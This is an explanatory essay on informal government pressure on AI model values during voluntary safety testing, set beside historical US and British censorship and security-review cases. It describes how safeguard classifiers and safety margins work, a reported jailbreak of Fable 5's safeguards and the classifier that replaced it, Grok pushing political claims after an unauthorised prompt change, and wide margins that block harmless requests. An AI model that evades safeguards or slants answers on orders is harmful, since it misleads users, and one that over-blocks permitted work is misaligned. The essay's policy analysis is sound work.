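# Informal government pressure on AI model values during voluntary safety testing

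## Model values, government testing and informal pressure

Government specialists in the United States and Britain test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. Most of this testing is done under agreements that a developer may decline. The testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and probe the safeguards against them. The same governments also buy AI systems, license their export and investigate the companies that build them, so a developer may care what officials think of its model for reasons unrelated to the test. The concern about informal pressure is that officials could use this contact to influence a model's values without any law or order. A model's values here are the dispositions its developer gives it, including what it says on contested questions, what it favours and what it declines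 to do.

Suppose a company shows an unreleased model to a team of officials, who spend two weeks checking whether it can write attack code. On a call near the end, one of them remarks that the model's answer to a question about immigration seemed slanted. The company releases the model a month later with a different answer. If its staff thought the official was right and felt free to ignore the remark, they took advice. If the official based the remark on a measurement that another tester could repeat, it was a finding. If the staff had reason to believe that a contract or an export licence depended on their response, they heard a threat. The official could have used the same words in all three cases, so a transcript of the call might not show which one occurred.

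### Where developers set a model's values

Some developers use written principles to train their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the document plays "a crucial role" in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. The people who compare and rate answers for OpenAI's training follow it, and OpenAI teaches some of its models to reason about it before answering.

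A company can edit such a document in an afternoon, but the edit doesn't change a model's behaviour until training catches up. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can lag behind a revision or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Outsiders can at least compare published versions, but few companies publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine leading AI companies, found detailed behaviour specifications at only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, though Meta had promised one.

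Developers use fine-tuning, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, to make a model follow principles consistently. They reward the answers they want, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes using this method to make Claude treat opposing political views with equal depth and rigour.

Fine-tuning a model is only slightly slower than editing a document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content. An update with one aim can affect other behavior, so a changed answer does not necessarily reflect the developer's intent.

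Outsiders see very little of this layer. A typical entry in the same notes, from March 2026, describes a model update in one sentence about tone and "teaser-style phrasing". Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that its summary of the model had not mentioned them. Nothing suggests that those changes affected political answers. But a developer could also change a model after an official's remark, between testing and release, and a reader of the public documents would have no way to notice.

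Developers can change a system prompt, the plain-language instructions they place ahead of every conversation, more quickly than anything that requires training. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and call for neutral terminology, alongside training for similar traits. Prompt edits can also take effect quickly. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 had directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

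Deliberate edits to a model's prompt can shift its answers on many questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt did not fully override the leanings from its training.

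The reporters could reconstruct these shifts because they had the old prompts. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute examined, only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, so outsiders could not do the same for most companies. Anthropic's disclosures cover its own website and mobile apps but not the interface through which other businesses build on Claude, and xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025. Published records can also be incomplete. When xAI blamed a line in Grok's prompt for a run of antisemitic posts in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in xAI's published prompt history. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity intentionally, but outsiders have to take that largely on trust because the company does not publish ChatGPT's prompt.

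### Safeguard classifiers and the safety margin

A refusal can come from outside the model. Many developers add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in unusual detail how these classifiers work in cybersecurity. Requests range from plainly safe, such as fixing a typing error in a program, through ambiguous, such as looking for weaknesses in code, to plainly dangerous, such as building a chain of software exploits. The developer has to choose where in this range blocking begins.

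Classifiers make mistakes, so a developer that starts blocking exactly where requests become dangerous will let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier and includes some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin also makes jailbreaks, wording tricks that get requests past the safeguards, less effective, because a weak jailbreak unlocks only the probably harmless requests in the margin.

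The classifier blocks ordinary users' harmless requests when they fall inside the margin, and a wider margin blocks more of them. Even a low error rate affects many users because harmless requests are so much more common than dangerous ones. For illustration, if one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly blocked 1 percent of the rest would turn away about a hundred harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Claude model, in June 2026 with a much larger margin than in any earlier launch, and expected users to find the result frustrating.

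Developers can retrain a classifier in weeks. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks. It blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model answers instead. Users can therefore see that a block has happened and, with enough attempts, that blocks have become more common, but they cannot see what separates blocked requests from allowed ones or who asked for that to change.

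### What testers receive and what they can do with it

In the United States, most of this testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can't learn whether a model is able to write an exploit if it refuses to.

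Companies described the access they give testers in answers to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as candidates for the final release. The most open access was to a "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also gave Britain's AI Security Institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content. Google switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. Anthropic has promised to give government evaluators early access to models and safeguards, and to have its own technical staff work beside them.

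This is a sensible way to look for dangers. It also lets officials notice political answers and comment on them in the regular conversations that testing involves. A helpful-only model is a poor basis for such comments, because the public will never use it and its answers may differ from those of the finished product.

Confidentiality makes a stray remark made during testing hard to trace. OpenAI's testers need the company's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings internal. Confidentiality is clearly useful when a report describes a working attack, but it would hide a comment about immigration just as well.

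NIST lists information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government as uses for test results. Its announcement mentions no power to block a release. But evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and other offices do have power over developers. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned of a reported way around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it without the involvement of any government tester. The order was also an open use of formal authority rather than informal pressure. Still, it gives developers reason to think that a test result about safeguards can reach officials with the power to restrict their models.

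### Jawboning, persuasion and coercion

Americans call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier applies the term to officials who use informal means to press others, usually private companies, into doing what the officials cannot or do not want to compel. Eugene Volokh (2025), another law professor, told a US Senate committee that the word covers both persuasion, in which officials rely on their reasons and the credibility of their office, and coercion, in which they rely on a stated or implied threat of retaliation. American courts generally treat coercion aimed at suppressing protected speech as unlawful and persuasion as lawful.

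A company that depends on the government may mistake an official's question for a demand. Volokh doubts that a disclaimer helps much if it promises only that the agency making contact will not retaliate, since companies worry about other, more powerful parts of the government. His example concerned social media, but the point also applies to a testing centre with no power to punish anybody.

Officials should still be able to raise concerns with companies, because they sometimes know things that a company does not. Volokh gives the example of a security official who warns a news outlet that a story will get intelligence sources killed and asks for a delay. The editors may be glad to know. An AI developer is in a similar position if an agency has classified knowledge of an attack that the developer's model makes easier, and the federal agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Lakier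 adds a democratic argument that some official pressure helps keep powerful, profit-seeking media and technology companies responsive to public concerns.

Both scholars nonetheless worry about secrecy, because informal pressure is easier to hide than a formal order. Lakier concedes that this makes the scale of such pressure difficult to judge. The absence of a recorded case is therefore weak evidence that no pressure was applied, though it doesn't suggest that any was.

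### Three kinds of official statement

Much confusion about government testing comes from failing to distinguish between the kinds of things officials tell developers. A capability finding describes what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard finding covers whether those safeguards hold, including whether they block too much. In a viewpoint request, officials ask the developer to change which opinions the model expresses or which side of a dispute it will help. Security review consists of capability and safeguard findings, and viewpoint requests fall outside it even when officials make them politely.

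The subject of a refusal does not show what kind of official statement prompted it. A model might decline to search a program for security flaws because officials reported that, without safeguards, it finds and exploits flaws that other models cannot. That is a capability finding, and a developer can dispute it with evidence. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The report also contained a safeguard finding, a form of words that got past the protections, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier. An official might instead ask the developer to refuse help with voting-machine software to people who doubt an election result, while leaving the model free to help those who defend it. That request also concerns cybersecurity,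 but it makes help depend on the user's position on the election.

The same distinctions apply to election propaganda. Anthropic tested whether its models could run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With the safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, which is a capability finding. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly all of them. In separate simulated conversations that imitated manipulators' tactics step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. Those are safeguard findings, and an official can fairly raise the remaining failures. But if a model declines to write posts in the voices of a hundred invented voters, and an official asks that it refuse only when those voters support the opposition, the official is making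 a viewpoint request.

A request about a model's viewpoint does not become a security matter just because it is based on a measurement. Anthropic also scores its models on even-handedness, and marks a model down if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. An official could cite a poor score accurately and be right that the model is slanted, but asking the company to correct the slant would still be a request about opinions. The same would be true of the remark about immigration, even if the official had a word count to support it.

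Cases are harder when a tester finds a real gap in a safeguard but the remedy favors one side. Suppose a tester shows how to obtain fake posts attacking the president and asks the developer to close the gap. The developer repairs the safeguard if it blocks fake posts about every politician, but it engages in viewpoint steering if it blocks only those that attack the president.

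## Informal censorship of books, films and broadcasts, and security review of manuscripts, 1950s to 2020

American courts worked out their first rules on jawboning in disputes over paperbacks, magazines and films. In the 1950s the FBI published figures showing a steep rise in violent crime among teenagers, and many people blamed what teenagers read and watched. Officials had little legal power to restrict this material. As Lakier recounts, the Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment protects trashy magazines and films as much as political speeches. In 1957 the Court confirmed that obscenity is unprotected, but defined it narrowly enough to exclude any treatment of sex with some social value.

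Prosecution was also slow. Louis Roos, a New York police captain, told a congressional committee in 1952 that he could arrest a bookseller and seize the stock, but months would pass before the criminal court finished the case. He asked what was supposed to happen in the meantime.

### Lists for booksellers and previews for cinemas

Police, prosecutors and state commissions found it quicker to send booksellers and publishers lists of titles they considered unfit for the public. They also watched new films before opening night and "advised" cinema owners to cancel the run or cut particular scenes. Some officials threatened to prosecute anyone who ignored them, while others gave an opinion and asked for cooperation. According to Lakier, both approaches were extremely effective.

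Lawyers who studied the practice at the time reached the same view. A 1955 Harvard Law Review note, cited by Lakier, described comic book dealers' compliance as "almost universal" and found that police hardly ever expected to prosecute. A second note, from 1957, reported that many officials frankly admitted their decisions would not survive in court. Both notes give observers' impressions rather than counts, but they agree with each other, and the officials had no obvious motive to admit acting outside the law.

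The officials may not have thought of themselves as censors. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) quotes a Rhode Island commission that studied such publications and reported in 1956 that "the issue is not censorship but one of self-defense." The commission thought it could do little more than urge publishers "to clean house."

Booksellers complied because resisting was much riskier than dropping a title. A 1954 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review explained their reasoning. A shop sells many books and depends very little on any one of them. Its competitors receive the same list, so it loses no customers to them by dropping a title. An owner who refuses risks a fine or a short jail term, and even an acquittal may not repair the reputation of someone accused of corrupting children. A bookseller could therefore sensibly remove a book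 even when almost certain of winning in court.

Lakier extends this reasoning to other businesses that carry other people's speech, such as radio stations and social media platforms. She contrasts them with the steel companies that President Kennedy pressed in 1962 to hold down their prices. Kennedy could threaten the companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts, and they complied, but within a year they had all raised prices again. Prices were central to their business, so complying cost them a great deal, whereas a radio station loses little by dropping a few minor songs.

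An AI developer has more of its own work at stake than a bookseller does, because it built the model. But on any single contested question, its position is closer to the bookseller's, because few customers will leave over one changed answer, and officials who dislike the old answer may control something the company badly wants.

The people with a reason to fight were the publishers and authors, who often did not know what an official had said to a shop. When they did sue, lower courts disagreed with one another. A federal court in Iowa ruled in 1960 that police had not violated the First Amendment, because the magazines could return to the stands if sellers were willing to risk prosecution. Some other courts ruled for the distributors because officials had taken their property without due process. Others found a First Amendment violation because sellers could not refuse in practice.

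### Bantam Books v. Sullivan

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in a case from Rhode Island, where the legislature had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. The commission could educate the public about indecent publications and recommend prosecutions, but it could not prosecute or ban anything. Its members reviewed books and magazines and voted on whether each was objectionable for readers under 18. They gave publishers no notice or hearing before listing a title, and the Court noted that the state provided no way for a judge to review the decision.

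The commission then wrote to distributors on official stationery. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission had sent at least 35 such notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler that supplied four New York publishers' paperbacks to most of the state. In a typical notice, the commission asked for Silverstein's "cooperation" or thanked him for it in advance, and told him that the local police had the same list. It usually also mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions.

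Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles. He sent his staff round the shops to collect unsold copies and shipped them back to the publishers. He testified that he did this "rather than face the possibility of some sort of a court action". A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done, and Silverstein could normally tell him how many copies had been returned. The commission had judged only whether the books were suitable for readers under 18, but withdrawing them made them unavailable to adults as well.

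Rhode Island argued that the notices were only advice, because the commission had no power to punish anyone and was just exhorting booksellers and telling them their legal rights. The state's supreme court agreed. It reasoned that distributors could ignore the commission because they had nothing to fear except prosecution, and no reason to fear that if the books were not obscene.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. It accepted that Silverstein would not have broken the law by refusing, but relied on the trial court's finding that he had not complied voluntarily. The commission had phrased its notices almost as orders, and police had followed up with visits. The Court said that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers, and that it would be naive to treat the lists as legal advice.

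The Court objected mainly that the commission had made criminal trials unnecessary. At a trial, a prosecutor must prove that a book is obscene, and the defendant can respond. The commission got the same result with a letter, even when the book was legal. Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the listed titles were not obscene. The justices did not decide which titles were obscene, because the scheme was unlawful either way.

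The Court still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely wanted to help him obey a valid law and avoid prosecution. It did not adopt the stricter rule requested by the Authors League of America, which would have made any official list of objectionable books unconstitutional. The League argued that such a list would reduce sales with or without a threat. Lakier reads the decision as depending on what officials intend, which a court infers from their words, the setting and how the recipient was likely to understand them.

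*American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints two opinions by justices who thought the majority had exaggerated the problem. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result, blamed "certain inept phrases" in the notices, such as a claim to have given the police an "order". He believed the commission could keep sending its findings to distributors and police if it dropped those phrases. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, thought "a word to the wise" would have been enough to fix the problem. A distributor who disagreed with the commission could sue, or keep selling the book and wait to be prosecuted.

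Harlan's remedy works only if someone uses it. According to a footnote in the majority opinion, distributors usually would not, because losing a few titles does them too little economic harm. Clark's remedy might have made matters worse. A commission that wrote more politely could have sent the same lists to the same police stations and still had the books removed from sale, while leaving less evidence for a court.

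Later courts had to decide how far officials could go without making open threats. In 1968 a federal court in New York ruled against a police commissioner who had stationed uniformed officers in shops that sold sexually suggestive books. The officers threatened nobody and refused to explain why they were there, but sales fell by as much as half. In 2003 a federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed over a letter from the Staten Island borough president to a billboard company. He had called a group's anti-gay religious billboards unwelcome and reminded the company of the money it made on the island. He had no direct authority over the company, but the court thought it could reasonably have feared the influence he did have.

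Other judges wanted something closer to an explicit threat. In 1984 an appeals court dismissed a complaint about a Pennsylvania borough that had "politely but firmly suggested" that a bank remove billboards from the bank's land. The court found no coercion, even though the bank manager testified that he wanted to stay in the borough's good graces and the bank had a large development that would need the borough's approval. In 1991 another appeals court rejected a claim by Penthouse and Playboy over a letter on Justice Department letterhead that had invited retailers to answer "allegations" that they sold pornography. Several chains had immediately stopped selling the magazines. The Supreme Court did not return to the subject until NRA v. Vullo in 2024.

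These decisions are hard to reconcile. The bank depended on the borough at least as much as the billboard company depended on the Staten Island official, and both received polite letters. For most of this period, a company that agreed to a polite request from an agency it depended on could not have predicted whether a court would call the request coercive.

### Film licensing and Freedman v. Maryland

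Some states censored films openly. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a Board of Censors and made it a crime to show one without a licence. According to *Freedman v. Maryland*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, only four states and a few cities still censored films in 1962. That year Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, set out with a film distributor to challenge Maryland's system. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film that nobody objected to, without submitting it. The state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

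Freedman attacked the board's procedure but did not dispute that a state could ask to see films in advance. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor whose film it rejected had to go to court and prove that the film was lawful. In the one reported case that gave dates, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six months to win on appeal.

The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1965. Justice William Brennan, who had also written the Bantam Books opinion, wrote that because "the censor's business is to censor", a censor may be less alert than a court to the value of free expression. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, which supported his point. Brennan also recognised that an exhibitor has too little at stake in one picture to pay for a long lawsuit, and a distributor can show the film in another state instead.

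Brennan therefore set conditions for compulsory review. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest possible time. The court must then decide promptly. He pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a possible model. Under that law, a judge held a hearing one day after the two sides set out their positions and ruled within two days of its end. Two justices, William Douglas and Hugo Black, would have abolished film censorship however quick the review.

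These conditions limit a power to forbid publication. They don't apply directly to a voluntary scheme, where the reviewer has no such power and there is no refusal for a court to overturn. The parties can still agree to two of the safeguards, by requiring the reviewer to give evidence for any change they want and by setting a date for the review to end. A deadline is useful even when the reviewer can't block a release, because a company that wants to stay on good terms may wait until it hears back.

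Prompt court review is much harder to reproduce. Maryland's board had to notify an exhibitor immediately when it rejected a film or ordered a cut, which gave him a decision to challenge. An official who only drops a hint gives a company no decision to challenge. If the company follows the hint because it fears a penalty, Bantam Books is the more relevant precedent, but somebody still has to discover the hint and sue.

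### The FCC and drug lyrics

Radio and television stations had more to lose than booksellers, because they had to renew their licences with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). When the commission became concerned about songs that seemed to glorify illegal drugs, it issued *Licensee Responsibility to Review Records Before Their Broadcast*, a public notice dated March 5, 1971. The notice left each station to judge whether a record promoted drug use and banned no songs, but it required a responsible person at the station, such as a management-level executive, to know the lyrics. The commission warned that playing records without this knowledge would raise "serious questions" about whether a station's continued operation was in the public interest.

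Commissioner Robert E. Lee was more direct, writing in a statement attached to the notice that he hoped it would "discourage, if not eliminate" the playing of such records. Nicholas Johnson, the only commissioner to dissent, told stations he thought the majority meant that they should take the drug songs off the air or expect trouble at license renewal.

About five weeks later the FCC's complaints bureau gave broadcasters the names of 22 songs with "so-called drug-oriented" lyrics that the Army had identified. In a statement published with the court decision on the episode, Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that stations passed the names around the industry as a "do not play" list, and that some stopped playing any song by certain artists, whatever its subject. Justice William Douglas later wrote that some stations also fired announcers for playing suspect songs.

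The songs also raised doubts about whether drugs were the real target. Johnson had attended a Defense Department briefing on drugs, first prepared for radio and record executives at the White House. The presenters singled out lyrics they considered pro-drug, including a line by the Doors announcing that war was out and peace was "the new thing", and others that mocked people who bought bigger cars and insurance. Johnson concluded that many of the lyrics were social commentary with no connection to drugs. He fiercely opposed the policy, but he quoted the lines, so readers could judge for themselves. The FCC had not consulted the federal narcotics bureau, whose director strongly doubted that lyrics had any connection with drug use.

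On April 16 the FCC disowned the list and said that stations alone could decide which records to play, but in the same order it repeated that a broadcaster "could jeopardize his license" by failing to exercise responsibility in this area. Later that year the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, told a Senate subcommittee that the commission had not banned drug lyrics. Moments later a senator asked what he would do about a station whose songs, in the commission's unanimous judgment, promoted drug use, and Burch replied that he would probably vote to take away its licence.

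Yale Broadcasting, a small licensee, wrote a six-page policy and asked the FCC whether it was enough. Yale proposed to address drug abuse through news and public service programmes without changing its music. The FCC called the policy too "abstract" and declined to answer. Yale then sued and lost. Wilkey (1973), in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, treated the April order as the FCC's definitive position and read it as only a reminder that stations should know what they broadcast. He added that nobody had lost a licence and that the FCC had recently renewed Yale's.

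Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case. He argued that judges had to consider what the FCC had done as well as the language of its final order, and that the harm began as soon as stations changed their programmes to avoid punishment. In a footnote he quoted Clay Whitehead, a White House official, who had said that the point of the sword of Damocles is "that it hangs, not that it drops," referring to the value of a threat to a broadcaster's licence.

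Bazelon's colleagues declined, and so did the Supreme Court in October 1973, with Douglas dissenting. Bazelon had the better argument about the facts. A reader who saw only the April order would find a mild policy and an explicit disavowal, and would not learn that stations had already thrown out the records. The episode is nonetheless well documented, because the FCC published its notice and orders and its commissioners argued with one another in print.

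### The Family Viewing Hour

The FCC's next chairman, Richard Wiley, did more of his work in private. In June 1974 a House committee directed the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. Wiley's staff proposed formal steps, including a public inquiry and new rules. *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc* (Sneed, 1979) recounts that Wiley chose jawboning because he believed many of the formal proposals would raise serious First Amendment problems.

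Between October 1974 and April 1975 he or his staff held five meetings with industry representatives. He gave three speeches warning that the government might have to step in if broadcasters did nothing, and he telephoned network executives. According to Lakier, he raised the prospect of a hearing that "the networks would not like" and of rules tying licence renewals more closely to programming. He thought such rules would be unconstitutional. In April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters announced the family viewing policy, under which stations would keep unsuitable entertainment out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it.

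Writers, directors, actors and producers whose programmes the policy affected, including the makers of *All in the Family*, sued, but the networks did not. At trial the network executives testified that they had made the final decision themselves. Ferguson (1976), in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, did not believe them and found, after weeks of testimony and hundreds of exhibits, that the threat of regulation had been an indispensable cause of the policy. Wiley's writings from the time contradicted the executives' account.

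Ferguson declined to rule on whether the family hour was a good idea. Broadcasters could keep it if they chose it independently, even if an official had suggested it. He also refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back to its earlier slot. Officials could make suggestions but not back them with threats. If the FCC wanted to change industry policy, it had to use formal rulemaking, with public notice and a record, rather than "closed-door negotiating sessions".

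In 1979 the appeals court set the decision aside without ruling on the First Amendment claims, because it thought the FCC should consider them first. Judge Joseph Sneed remarked that jawboning had "long been in use in government generally" and doubted some of Ferguson's central conclusions. The FCC reviewed its former chairman's conduct and found in 1983 that the networks could have resisted him. Lakier compares this review to setting a fox to guard a henhouse, and it is hard to see its finding as independent. Ferguson's judgment still has no force as precedent, but it remains valuable as evidence. A company that has given way to an official may sincerely describe the choice as its own, and Ferguson needed the official's papers to show otherwise.

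### Defence notices in Britain

In all of these cases, officials objected to the moral or social influence of what people read, saw or heard. Other officials review texts for military and intelligence secrets, which is closer to what AI testers do when they look for dangerous capabilities. Even then, officials can apply a much looser standard than secrecy. Lakier notes that during the Cold War, American officials persuaded newspapers to shelve articles that the officials thought would damage military morale.

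Since 1912, Britain has run a voluntary system of press notices, now called Defence and Security Media Advisory notices. A joint committee of senior officials and media representatives agrees on five standing notices, which describe the kinds of information editors should be careful with: military operations, weapons, intelligence work and special forces, sensitive sites, and people in sensitive posts. The committee's secretary, traditionally a retired military officer, advises editors on particular stories. The advice is not legally binding, but the Official Secrets Acts apply whether or not an editor asked for it.

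The committee publishes its notices and the minutes of its meetings. It keeps individual conversations with editors confidential, which makes editors more willing to call but means the two sides may later disagree about what was said. This happened in 1967, when Chapman Pincher of the Daily Express reported that the authorities were routinely examining private cables sent out of Britain. Pincher had discussed the story over lunch with the committee's secretary, Colonel Leslie Lohan, and left believing that the notices did not cover it.

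Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that the newspaper had breached the D-notices. An inquiry under Lord Radcliffe found that it had not, and Wilson's government published a paper rejecting that conclusion. Lohan resigned. The story had embarrassed the government, and Wilson used the security system to accuse the newspaper that published it. But the notices had a written scope, so Radcliffe could check the accusation against it.

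### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

American cryptographers faced a similar arrangement a few years later. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing work on codes, a field that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had had almost to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to warn a professional society that publishing such work might break arms export rules. The agency said he had written as a private citizen, but researchers had good reason to wonder whether that was true.

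The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted some protection against damaging publications. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought together a group of academics and an NSA representative, and in 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA would comment promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. Authors and journals could refuse. They could also take disputes with the agency to a five-member advisory committee, but its recommendation would not bind them either. The NSA would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown a need for restraints that could damage research.

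The scheme confined the agency to a technical subject and gave authors a reason for each objection. It helped them less when their employer wanted to please the government. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing new methods of encryption. The agency advised against publication, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed to hold the paper back. The public learned of it because a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. The NSA may have had a sound security reason. But Xerox had much more at stake in its relationship with the government than in one paper, and so was in roughly the same position as a 1950s bookseller with a listed paperback.

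### Prepublication review and the Bolton dispute

Many people who have held US security clearances must submit their writing to the government before publication because they signed agreements to do so. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the government's right to take the profits from a book on Vietnam that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, even though the government did not contend that the book contained classified information. Reviewers may remove only classified material, not passages that merely embarrass officials, and authors can challenge cuts in court. The process also leaves a written record of the submitted text, the passages reviewers marked, and the agency's final approval.

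John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted his memoir to the National Security Council at the end of 2019. Ellen Knight, a career official on loan from the National Archives, led the review. After about four months of going through the manuscript with him, she concluded in late April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information. The White House did not send Bolton the approval letter. Michael Ellis, a political appointee on the council's staff, began a second review in May and decided that the book still contained classified material. Bolton went ahead with publication without the letter, and the Justice Department sued him in June.

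Knight gave her account of the motives in a September 2020 letter from her lawyer, Kenneth Wainstein. According to the letter, Bolton's side asked her to give priority to his chapter on Ukraine, which he wanted cleared while the Senate was trying the president over the same events, and officials told her to delay her answer. She also alleged that Ellis had no training for such a review and had marked passages that were not classified, and that government lawyers pressed her for hours to sign a statement supporting the lawsuit. She refused, and her post at the council ended soon afterwards. She believed that political appointees had taken over a process meant to be apolitical. The White House denied this.

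The judge, Royce Lamberth, refused to block the book because copies had already gone out across the country, but after reading the government's sealed evidence he thought Bolton had probably disclosed classified information. That conflicts with Knight's finding, and no court resolved the disagreement because the Justice Department dropped the case in 2021. Ellis may therefore have been right that some passages were classified, even if Knight was right about why he was reviewing them. Knight's account became public because the government sued Bolton and her lawyer's letter entered the court file.

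## Pressure through banks and insurers, 2013 to 2025

Bank examiners work far more closely with the companies they review than a film board did with a cinema. The largest American banks have examiners working with them year-round, and smaller ones can expect a full examination every twelve to eighteen months. Examiners can ask for almost any record. They often judge matters of degree, such as whether managers understand a risk well enough, and these judgments help determine a confidential rating. A poor rating raises what a bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from buying a competitor.

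Examination reports are also confidential by law. They belong to the regulator, and a bank generally may not show them to outsiders without permission. The rule has a good reason, since a published criticism could frighten depositors into a run on a sound bank. But it also means a customer who loses an account may never learn that an examiner suggested closing it.

Like bank examiners, government testers of AI models see things the public can't, make judgments of degree and work in confidence. But they issue no rating, and a developer can stop cooperating, which a bank cannot. Banking therefore shows how informal pressure works when the reviewer has a great deal of power of its own. The same words from an AI tester would usually put less pressure on a developer.

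The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller US banks. In *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015), the agency's Office of Inspector General found that FDIC examiners commonly used "moral suasion" to change a bank's behaviour before a problem called for formal action. Two FDIC manuals treated moral suasion as sufficient in many cases, but no policy defined it.

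### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012 lawyers at the Justice Department proposed a new way to stop merchants who defrauded consumers. These merchants needed payment processors, and the processors needed banks, so the lawyers decided to investigate both. They called the project Operation Choke Point. Between February and August 2013 the department issued 60 subpoenas to companies where it believed it had evidence of possible fraud.

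Many of the subpoenas came with copies of guidance from bank regulators. A footnote in the FDIC's guidance listed merchants that might pose a higher risk, including payday lenders, pornographers, online sellers of tobacco and guns, and sellers of magazine subscriptions. Many such businesses are legal. Department staff told the inspector general that they had attached the guidance to explain the risks and help banks find the right documents. But a banker who received the list with a federal fraud subpoena could easily have read it as a warning against serving those businesses.

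The Republican-led House Oversight Committee concluded in *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014) that the operation had forced banks to drop lawful merchants. In a second report that December, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), the committee alleged that FDIC policymakers had debated how to make sure bankers saw the agency's list of high-risk merchant categories and would "get the message." The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, conceded that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships with those merchants. He called this a "failure" by the agency, according to American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters*.

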